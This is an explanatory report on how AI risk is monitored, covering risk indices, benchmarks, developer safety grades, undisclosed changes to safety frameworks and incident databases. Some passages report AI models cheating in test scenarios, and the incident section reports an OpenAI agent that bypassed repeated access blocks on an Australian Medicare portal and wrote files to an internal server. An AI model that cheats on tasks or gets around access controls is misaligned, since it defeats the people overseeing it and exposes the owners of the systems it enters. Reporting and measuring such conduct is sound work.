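A single average of the domains would have hidden this split. A plausible reason for it is that developers can block known jailbreaks one by one and train a model to refuse whole classes of request, but have no similarly direct way to make it honest about its own intentions.

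The newsletter published the announcement on May 29, about two months after the quarter ended. That is quick for a statistical report, but some developers replace their models in about the same time.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. In August, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rises in the first report were 17% to 50% over a year, so a severalfold rise would be a sharp break in the trend.

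The reported rise may partly reflect a change in method, because it arrived with a new version of the platform. It is unclear from the headline whether Concordia AI changed the tests or the formula, or whether it scored older models again. Without that information, readers can't tell how much of the rise comes from the models. In a hypothetical case, the riskiest model under version 1 has an index of 10, and the riskiest new model under version 2.0 has 40. The whole fourfold rise comes from the new models only if the old model still scores 10 under version 2.0. If it scores 20, the change in method doubled the index and the new models doubled it again.

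An index can also rise severalfold because its formula includes a threshold. Suppose an index counts only capability above an expert's score of 50. When a model improves from 55 to 70, its score rises by 27%, but its excess over the expert grows from 5 to 20, so its index quadruples if its safeguards stay the same. This may be a sensible way to measure risk, since help below expert level may be of little use to an expert attacker. But readers would need to know that the large increase came from a modest gain just above the threshold.

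Concordia AI has already used thresholds in a framework that it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025. The framework sets a *yellow line*, which gives early warning, and a *red line*, which marks intolerable risk. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough. In the yellow zone, between the two lines, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. Past the red line, it must suspend development or deployment. Early tests under the framework placed every recent model in the green or yellow zone. Like the NRC's colours, the zones determine what a developer should do, but they hide any change within a zone. A continuous index shows these smaller changes but not when to act, so the two work best together.

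### Best-so-far lines at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the limit of what AI can do by plotting the record score in each area over time. The first edition uses AISI's own evaluations since November 2023 and covers models released from 2022 to October 2025.

AISI grades its cyber tasks by how much experience a person usually needs to complete them. In 2023, models could handle apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began to complete expert tasks, which typically require ten years or more. The success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. In chemistry and biology, models now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory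 problems.

AISI's results are easier to interpret than a score of 88.0 because AISI describes a task's difficulty by the experience a person would need to complete it. A security official can picture what an amateur could do with an assistant that has ten years of practice, although a model that has begun to complete expert tasks may not complete them reliably. AISI also restricts access to its tests, so outsiders have to trust its description of what an expert task is.

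A best-so-far line is suitable for tracking what the strongest available model can do, but it would mislead if applied to safeguards. Suppose that three models on the market fail against 30%, 10% and 2% of attacks. The line would be at 2%, but an attacker would use the model that fails 30% of the time. Concordia AI's cumulative maximum avoids this problem by tracking the riskiest model, but it cannot fall, even after the developer withdraws that model. To let the line show improvement, a monitor could plot the highest risk among the models available on each date.

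### A ranking, a tracker and an observatory

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes an AI Dashboard with a risk index on which a lower score is better. In late 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score and called it the safest frontier model at that time. This fits Concordia AI's finding that the Claude family had low indices. Agreement between two monitors is better evidence than either result alone, provided they use different tests. But because a ranking is relative, a model can stay first while becoming less safe if its competitors become less safe even faster, and it can lose first place without changing when a better model appears.

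Gray Swan publishes separate results for each hazard and each release. In December 2026, its Frontier Hazard Tracker had 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and had reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks and draw the attacks from 19 public competitions in which people try to break AI systems. The competitions and related testing have produced 8.5 million conversations. The attacks are more realistic than those a small team could invent, but attacks from later competitions may be stronger, which would make results from different dates hard to compare.

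The report on Gemini 4 Neon has eight results, including a 6.2% chance that a single attempt will extract help with biological weapons. Not every model has a result on every benchmark, so comparing models one benchmark at a time is safer.

Even a single benchmark's average can hide variation between scenarios. Gray Swan's cheating rate is the mean of 25 scenarios, and for Gemini 4 Neon it is 8.0%. A model would get that figure if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case a customer could avoid those two kinds of task, but in the first the model might occasionally cheat on any task. Publishing the rate for each scenario would distinguish these cases without revealing the test items.

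Gray Swan also sells security testing and protective software, and its customers include AI developers. This gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with some of the companies it measures and to make the hazards look serious. These incentives do not mean that its figures are wrong, but readers cannot rule out bias by repeating the tests because the company keeps its test items private. An independent auditor with access to the items could repeat the tests on a sample of models to check for bias.

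The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, used one method to assess specialised biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate, for their Global Risk Index. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they assessed 57 leading tools and rated 13 of them red, for high concern. Several of these could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated amber, meaning they need case-by-case review, and the remaining 29 fell into neither category.

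The index describes the tools at a single point in time, and RAND considers such assessments too static for policymakers. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will update the ratings continuously. Automated searches will find new tools, a specialised language model will do a first screening based on their technical descriptions, and experts will review the tools that matter most. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get the details.

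Continuous searching will change the sample as well as the dates. In the original index, 13 of the 57 tools (23%) were red. If the observatory added 40 tools and rated six of them red, the number of red tools would rise to 19, but their share would fall to 20%. The original tools were state-of-the-art, and an automated search is likely to pick up many minor ones, so the share could keep falling even as the danger grows. The number of red tools would be more useful, along with how many of the newly found ones already existed when RAND made the first index.

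RAND is also planning a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, and it stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. Developers will all answer the same questions, but their answers will still be self-reported.

These monitors of released products cannot cover the models that developers keep for internal use. METR, a US research non-profit, examined some of these internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies use them. METR assessed all four companies by the same method, covering the models' capabilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals that people intend) and how the companies monitor them. If METR repeats the assessment with the same questions, it could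 become the first series to compare developers on models that the public cannot use. The companies would have to grant access each time, and a refusal would leave a gap in the data, possibly when the risk was greatest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* asks several leading AI models each week to research and estimate the probability of various catastrophes. It does not test safeguards, and its estimates can change because of changes in the forecasting models as well as changes in the world.

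### Series that developers measure themselves

Some quantities can be measured only from inside a company. For example, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. No other developer reports this quantity in the same form, so the index can only show change over time at Anthropic.

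The increase in the share of work led by Claude is hard to judge because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If a newer model did the rating in August, part of the increase could come from that model having rated Claude's role more generously. Suppose the August model re-rated the February work and put Claude's share at 8% instead of 1%. Seven of the 25 percentage points of increase would then come from the change of rater and 18 from the change in the work. Anthropic could run this check, and human raters could score a sample of the same work to test whether the models judge Claude too favourably.

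The share also depends on how the company divides its work into projects. If Claude leads hundreds of small experiments that nobody would have run before, its share of projects rises even if people still do everything they did a year earlier. Weighting each project by the staff time it would otherwise have needed would reduce the problem, but someone would have to estimate that time.

Anthropic also rates its own risks in a report it issues every three to six months. CBINEWS's *Anthropic披露最强未发布模型Model 2* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, describes the August edition. One risk it covers is that a model with access to an organisation's systems might disrupt the organisation's operations or decisions. Anthropic rated this risk very low in February and raised the rating to low in August because of recent security incidents involving its models. Verbal ratings like these are ordered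 but have no unit, so a reader cannot tell how much the risk rose. The change does show that the company is willing to report an increase in risk.

The same edition disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, which was more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and which staff were already using heavily.

The August report also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Anthropic expects that problems could begin once AI has doubled the pace of progress. CBINEWS reports that the company judged it had not reached this point, but had become less confident because its best internal benchmarks could no longer keep up with its models.

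METR published an outside check within three months, on November 5, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that progress at the company, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. That is about the level at which Anthropic expected problems to begin. The two assessments may not measure the same thing, and the true figure could be well below or above two. Even so, METR's estimate is a strong reason not to rely on the August judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

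Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. McCandlish said it was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the public then has to rely on METR, and Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. This would make repeated measurements easier, but METR's ability to make them would still depend on company policy rather than law.

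*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the 2026 proposal for tracking this kind of work, offers a way towards measures that several developers could use. For Anthropic's measure to be comparable across companies, they would have to agree on what it means for a model to lead a project, count projects in the same units and let the same outside raters score a sample from each company. An auditor could publish each company's percentage of model-led projects while keeping the projects confidential. That would reveal far less to competitors than the evidence Anthropic redacted, and it would let the public compare Anthropic's 26% with another company's figure.

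## Grading developers' safety practices and combining the grades

Tests of models reveal little about what a developer would do with a bad result, or whether its staff could safely report one. Several organisations therefore grade the developers themselves, mostly from documents the developers publish. A panel of experts grades them twice a year for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Other graders use fixed checklists, which leave less room for opinion.

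### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It chooses the companies and indicators and collects the evidence, but leaves the grading to outside experts. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
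- **Current Harms** (9) covers safety benchmark scores, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety Frameworks** (4) covers the company's written plan for managing severe risks.
- **Existential Safety** (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance & Accountability** (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
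- **Information Sharing** (10) covers what the company tells the public and governments, and its stance on regulation.

For each domain, the institute's staff fill in evidence sheets on every company, drawing on technical reports, company policies, benchmark results and journalism. They also send each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely publish, such as how they handle internal complaints. Five of the nine companies returned it in 2026. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation and recent US state laws, so that reviewers know what companies in each country already have to do.

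Reviewers then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may care most about outside testing and another about the company's own tests. Each letter has a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. If *n* reviewers grade a domain, its score is the average of their *n* grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores:

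overall score = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + *D*₄ + *D*₅ + *D*₆) ÷ 6

Weighting the domains equally makes an indicator's weight depend on its domain. If reviewers treated all the indicators in a domain alike, each one in Safety Frameworks would make up 4.2% of the overall score, compared with 1.7% for each one in Information Sharing.

The index also uses evidence from other monitors. Current Harms includes benchmark results from the Center for AI Safety, so when a company scores well on both the index and that organisation's dashboard, the two scores are partly based on the same evidence.

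Future of Life Institute published the first edition in November 2024. No two editions since have had the same number of companies or indicators.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | Anthropic, 2.13 | Meta, 0.65 |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | Anthropic, 2.64 | DeepSeek, 0.37 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Anthropic, 2.67 | Alibaba Cloud, 0.98 |
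| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Anthropic, 2.66 | Mistral, 0.33 |

A different company gets the lowest score in each edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, and that score depends heavily on which companies the institute includes. The institute first included Mistral, a French developer, in Summer 2026, so a comparison with the Winter edition (2025) has to be made company by company.

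| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
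| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

Existential Safety is the weakest domain. On the scorecard, Anthropic and OpenAI have a D+, Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six companies have an F. The institute's written summary gives C- as the upper limit for this domain, but no company's grade on the scorecard is that high.

### Did practices get worse between the two editions?

Seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions scored lower in Summer 2026. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, though its score fell by only 0.03. The published grades are consistent with a rule that gives each company the highest letter grade whose value its score has reached. A C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI's score was just above that in December and just below it in July. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade, OpenAI would have received a C+ both times.

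OpenAI's change of 0.03 is also too small to distinguish from disagreement among reviewers. Suppose five reviewers grade each of the six domains, and their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two steps on the letter scale. If the 30 grades were independent, the standard error of the overall score would be 0.7/√30, or about 0.13, which is more than four times the change.

The average across all companies fell from 1.56 to 1.27, but much of the drop comes from adding Mistral. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell to 1.39.

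The panel also changed, with two of the eight reviewers leaving and one joining. If the two who left had been generous graders, scores could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. For example, suppose the six who stayed gave a company an average of 1.5 in both editions, the two who left had each given it 2.1, and the newcomer gave it 1.2. The company's score would fall from 1.65 to 1.46. But a stricter panel would probably have marked down the three leading companies too, and their scores fell by at most 0.07.

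Both new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are in Current Harms, so they cannot explain changes in other domains. In Risk Assessment, which kept the same six indicators, six of the eight companies got a lower grade. OpenAI took the lead in that domain even though its grade there fell from B to C+.

A company's grades also depend partly on whether it returns the survey. Replying is an indicator in Information Sharing, and the answers give reviewers evidence about whistleblowing, which is the subject of 16 survey questions and three of the four indicators in Governance & Accountability. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey in 2026, while Meta returned it after skipping it for the Winter edition. xAI's grade in Governance & Accountability fell from D to F, and Meta's rose from D to D+. Some of each change may reflect what the companies told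 the institute rather than how they treat their staff.

Ranks exaggerate Meta's progress. The company rose from sixth place to fourth, but would have done so even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that level.

The scores therefore give no good evidence of change at the three leading companies. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell far enough that disagreement among reviewers is unlikely to be the only cause, though a missing survey could account for part of xAI's fall. The institute could make the comparison more reliable by publishing an average for the six reviewers who served on both panels, without revealing their individual grades. It could also ask the new panel to regrade some of the old evidence sheets.

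### Normalising, weighting and aggregating

The OECD and European Commission handbook on composite indicators divides building an index into steps, three of which largely determine how a set of readings becomes a single score.

*Normalisation* puts readings with different units on one scale. A common method sets the lowest reading in the group to 0 and the highest to 100:

normalised score = 100 × (reading − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

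The drawback is that a company's score then depends on who else is in the group. Under this formula, Google DeepMind's overall score in the AI Safety Index would rise from 65 in Winter 2025 to 72 in Summer 2026, although its actual score fell. This is because Mistral's arrival and the falls in other companies' scores lowered the bottom of the scale. The institute avoids this problem by asking reviewers to grade against absolute standards. It still normalises the grades when it converts letters into numbers, which assumes that going from a D to a C is worth as much as going from a B to an A.

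*Weighting* determines how much each part counts. In an arithmetic mean, the weights set how much a gain in one part offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a company that loses a full grade in Existential Safety can make up for it by gaining a full grade in Information Sharing. If Existential Safety had twice the weight of Information Sharing, the company would need to gain two full grades.

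Weights can also change a ranking. On the 2026 scorecard, xAI is behind both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Without Current Harms, where xAI has an F and the other two have a C-, the average of xAI's letter grades would be 0.54, against 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai. These averages are rough because letter grades are less precise than the underlying scores, but a reader who thinks benchmark results are weak evidence of a company's practices could reasonably reverse the order of the three. The handbook advises index makers to repeat their calculations with other plausible choices and report how much the results change.

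*Aggregation* combines the weighted parts. Anthropic's six letter grades in Summer 2026 are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, in the order of the domains above. The rule for combining them determines how much Anthropic's higher grades in the other domains can offset its 1.3 for Existential Safety.

| Rule | Calculation | Anthropic | What can offset a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the six grades and divide by 6 | 2.55 | An equal gain in any other domain |
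| Geometric mean | Multiply the six grades and take the sixth root | 2.45 | An equal gain in proportion, so halving one grade cancels doubling another |
| Worst domain | Take the lowest grade | 1.3 | Nothing |

The published score of 2.66 is higher than 2.55 because the institute averages the reviewers' exact results, while the letters round them down.

The geometric mean gives companies more reason to work on their weakest domain. If Anthropic raised its Existential Safety grade by one step, from 1.3 to 1.7, its geometric mean would rise by 0.11. Raising Information Sharing by one step, from 3.3 to 3.7, would add less than half as much. Either step would raise the arithmetic mean by 0.07.

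An F counts as 0, so a single F makes the geometric mean zero. If the mean were calculated from the letter grades, all six companies with an F for Existential Safety would tie at zero, and the difference between Meta and Mistral would disappear. An index maker could avoid this by giving an F a small positive value, but that value would be arbitrary and would affect the results.

Even the direction of a small change can depend on the method of combining grades. Between the two editions, the arithmetic mean of Anthropic's letter grades rose from 2.50 to 2.55, the geometric mean rose from 2.33 to 2.45, and the lowest domain grade rose from 1.0 to 1.3, but the published score fell by 0.01.

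An arithmetic mean makes sense when strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, which is hard to defend for existential safety. If a company has no method for controlling a model, publishing more about the model does not help control it. The worst-domain rule prevents other grades from offsetting the weakest one, but it ignores five of the six grades and depends on the few reviewers who graded the weakest domain. A sensible index would report both the average and the lowest domain grade.

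### Fixed criteria for safety frameworks

Reviewers of the AI Safety Index choose their own weights within each domain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, instead scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria with fixed weights. The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which pairs risk indicators with control indicators. Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance each make up a quarter of the total score.

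Each criterion gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions a practice, 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then checked that the first two had treated the companies alike. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so a critic can dispute a single score, which is impossible with the confidential grades of the AI Safety Index.

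Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a framework is poor for its time.

They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well.

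The 54% may overstate what leading developers could easily do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. A company with less capable models gives up little by promising to pause or to submit to audits if it does not expect to have to keep the promise soon. Taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also selects some scores that are high because the researchers happened to judge generously.

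G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Advice from the people who set the criteria could raise a company's score by improving its risk management or by bringing its wording closer to the checklist.

Fixed criteria can also rank developers differently from expert judgement. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in SaferAI's assessment, while the AI Safety Index's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead overall. SaferAI's researchers credit Meta with more explicit commitments to risk modelling and to monitoring systems after release. SaferAI assessed only frameworks, whereas the index also covers research, testing and conduct.

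These scores are useful for tracking change mainly because researchers can apply the same criteria to a new version of a framework. In its February 2025 framework, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it might give such teams fuller versions of its publications, and it lost points on several criteria. But the scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

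### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A checklist that is fixed within one edition can change in the next. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, one point for each of 100 kinds of information they adequately disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

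| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | First 100 indicators, scored from public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators, scored from reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New indicators; researchers gathered the information for six companies |

The method changed each time, which may explain part of the sharp rise in these averages and the almost equally sharp fall that followed. In 2024, companies could publish new information in the reports they wrote for the index, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's rise to this. Some of the new points also came from companies clarifying that they did not use human workers to create training data, which made them more transparent but did not change their practices.

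For 2025, the researchers replaced the indicators for the first time. The new set covers more ways of acquiring data, how people use the models and how developers monitor them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy so that companies would earn points only for useful information. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points.

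Roughly half of the average score's drop from 58 came from four companies that entered the index in 2025: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline was still real. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower, with Mistral falling 37 points and Meta 29. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, a loss of information unrelated to the new indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher.

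The transparency index is designed to measure disclosure, and it covers much that has little to do with safety, such as how much water a company used in training and how it organises its staff. IBM's score of 95 is therefore only weak evidence that its models are safe, though it is good evidence that the company is open.

### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

People who grade frameworks need to know when the text changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers leave out changes when they describe a revision. He collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with changelogs, announcements and *redlines* (copies that mark every edit).

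The study traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company must disclose or what happens as a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn about it. He classed the change as announced if the account identified it and its direction, partially announced if the account named only the commitment or a general class of commitments, and silent if the account mentioned neither.

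Eight of the pairs had an account to check, and they contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. Two rates follow, depending on whether a partial announcement is good enough:

strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

For about a third of the changes, the developer indicated roughly where the text had changed without describing the change. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The earlier text of one level gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the new text mentioned only substantial acceleration from historical rates.

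The rates depend on whether Zhu counts commitments or sections. If a developer mentions a whole section in one line, counting each commitment separately produces several partial announcements. When he counted sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The study does not show that developers hid the weakening on purpose, since the staff who write a changelog may be more eager to describe what they have added.

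The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With these included, weakened commitments make up about 48% of all material changes. Whether the frameworks became weaker overall depends on how much the additions are worth, which a count does not measure.

Zhu compared versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, between which the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, and counted 56 weakened commitments, 4 strengthened ones and 26 additions. Yet Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade in the AI Safety Index rose from C+ to B- between the editions before and after that revision. Reviewers may have valued some of the additions highly, while Zhu counted major and minor promises equally. The two methods gave more similar results for Meta, whose 2026 revision added 57 commitments and whose grade rose from D+ to C-.

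Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest. Of its 86 material changes, 58 counted as silent under the strict measure. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no silent revision rate, even though it tells readers less about its changes than Anthropic does. A monitor that reported only this rate would leave out xAI, the least open developer.

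The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and the same model did most of the reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the rules and knew the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models agreed closely with his codes on which changes were material. Agreement on whether developers had announced the changes was only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Most of the disagreement was about the line between announced and partially announced, so the lenient rate is more trustworthy than the strict one. The study also counted changes that were part strengthening and part weakening as weakenings, but leaving them out reduces the 75% only to 70%.

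Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their safety practices. The EU and California already require developers to explain revisions, but an explanation can leave out individual changes. A complete list would also let graders rescore only the criteria that a new version affects, so updating grades frequently would take much less work.

### Objections to grading companies

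Critics can object that these systems reward disclosure instead of safety, since a careful company that publishes little may score below a careless one with a good policy team. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It therefore chooses indicators on which public evidence separates the companies and uses the survey to fill gaps. SaferAI's researchers argue that their criteria cover things a company ought to publish, because a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account.

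SaferAI's reply is a good defence of grading frameworks as public promises, but a framework score still does not measure how safely a company operates. That objection applies more strongly to the AI Safety Index, because its name suggests that it measures safety in practice. The index's Current Harms domain helps because it includes test results and incidents. The institute warns that this domain probably understates harm, since benchmarks miss problems such as self-harm linked to chatbots.

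Another objection is that the institute publishing the grades campaigns on AI risk. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute organised that statement. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on both would raise a company's overall score by 0.13. That is more than four times OpenAI's change between editions, but about a third of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

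The institute replies that independent experts do the grading, that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that staff apply the same search rules to every company. Those safeguards make favouritism between companies less likely. They do less to stop a shared outlook from affecting the grades, since the institute also picks the reviewers and indicators, and some reviewers campaign on AI. Sneha Revanur, for example, runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. A panel that thinks the whole industry is reckless could grade every company harshly and still rank them fairly, so the ranking is easier to trust than the absolute grades. Because the evidence sheets are public, a group with different views could grade the same material and show how much the reviewers' outlook affects the results.

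Finally, a developer may not follow its written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers acknowledge that a developer's conduct can differ from its score, and point to independent audits and legal penalties as ways to narrow the gap.

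The AI Safety Index partly addresses this problem by grading the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its record. Meta's policy did reasonably well, but the institute found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Journalists and former employees can supply evidence of conduct in cases like this, but they are much less likely to know whether a developer ran every promised safety test before a release. An auditor would need access to the company's internal records to find out.

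## Counting incidents and harm

Model tests and company grades are meant to anticipate harm, while incident counts are lagging indicators, which record events after they happen. The AI Safety Index includes serious incidents as an indicator, but most public figures on AI incidents come from databases compiled from news reports.

### How an event becomes a data point

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials said that the agent opened files and wrote others to an internal server, though it is not known to have reached anyone's personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the government. The AI Incident Database's page for Services Australia, the agency affected, lists the event as one incident, dated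 18 June, with six reports attached.

An event like this goes through five stages. It occurs, someone detects it, someone discloses it, a database classifies it as an AI incident, and the database then counts it as a new event or as part of an old one. Leaving duplicates aside:

recorded incidents = incidents that occur × share detected × share of those disclosed × share of those that the database includes

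Only the count on the left side of this equation is public. A change in any of the three shares changes the count, even if the amount of harm stays the same.

Disclosure depends heavily on journalists. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database, notes that the database began collecting official responses from developers and from the organisations that use their systems, but received very few. Counting reports instead of incidents would give a total about five times as high, and would mostly measure how much attention each event attracted.

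### Two databases with different rules

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that accepts reports from anyone. Its editors follow the written rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) revised in October. An entry needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. The system must also have helped cause the event, which editors judge by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

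The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm), and events that are neither. The models then classify each article, and the most common label among an event's articles replaces the event's original label. Finally, the software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a language model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

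| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Public reports, including news, court filings and company disclosures | News articles |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm in a specific event | Actual harm, or a hazard that could plausibly lead to it |
| Duplicates | Later reports join the existing incident | Software groups similar events, but late articles may create a new entry |
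| Latest figure | Incident numbers had reached at least 1846 in late 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, with newest entries from 10 November 2026 |

The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is about ten times as high, partly because it includes hazards. The monitor's front page listed ten entries dated 10 November, each of which adds one to the total. Four were hazards, including a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and an entry about Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. One of the other six was about a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid.

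The inclusion rules also differ for minor faults. The monitor has an entry, the OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), for an outage that caused no harm under the OECD's definition, according to the monitor's automatic explanation. Atherton and McGregor exclude routine outages, however many users they affect, unless someone documents a serious consequence such as interrupted emergency care.

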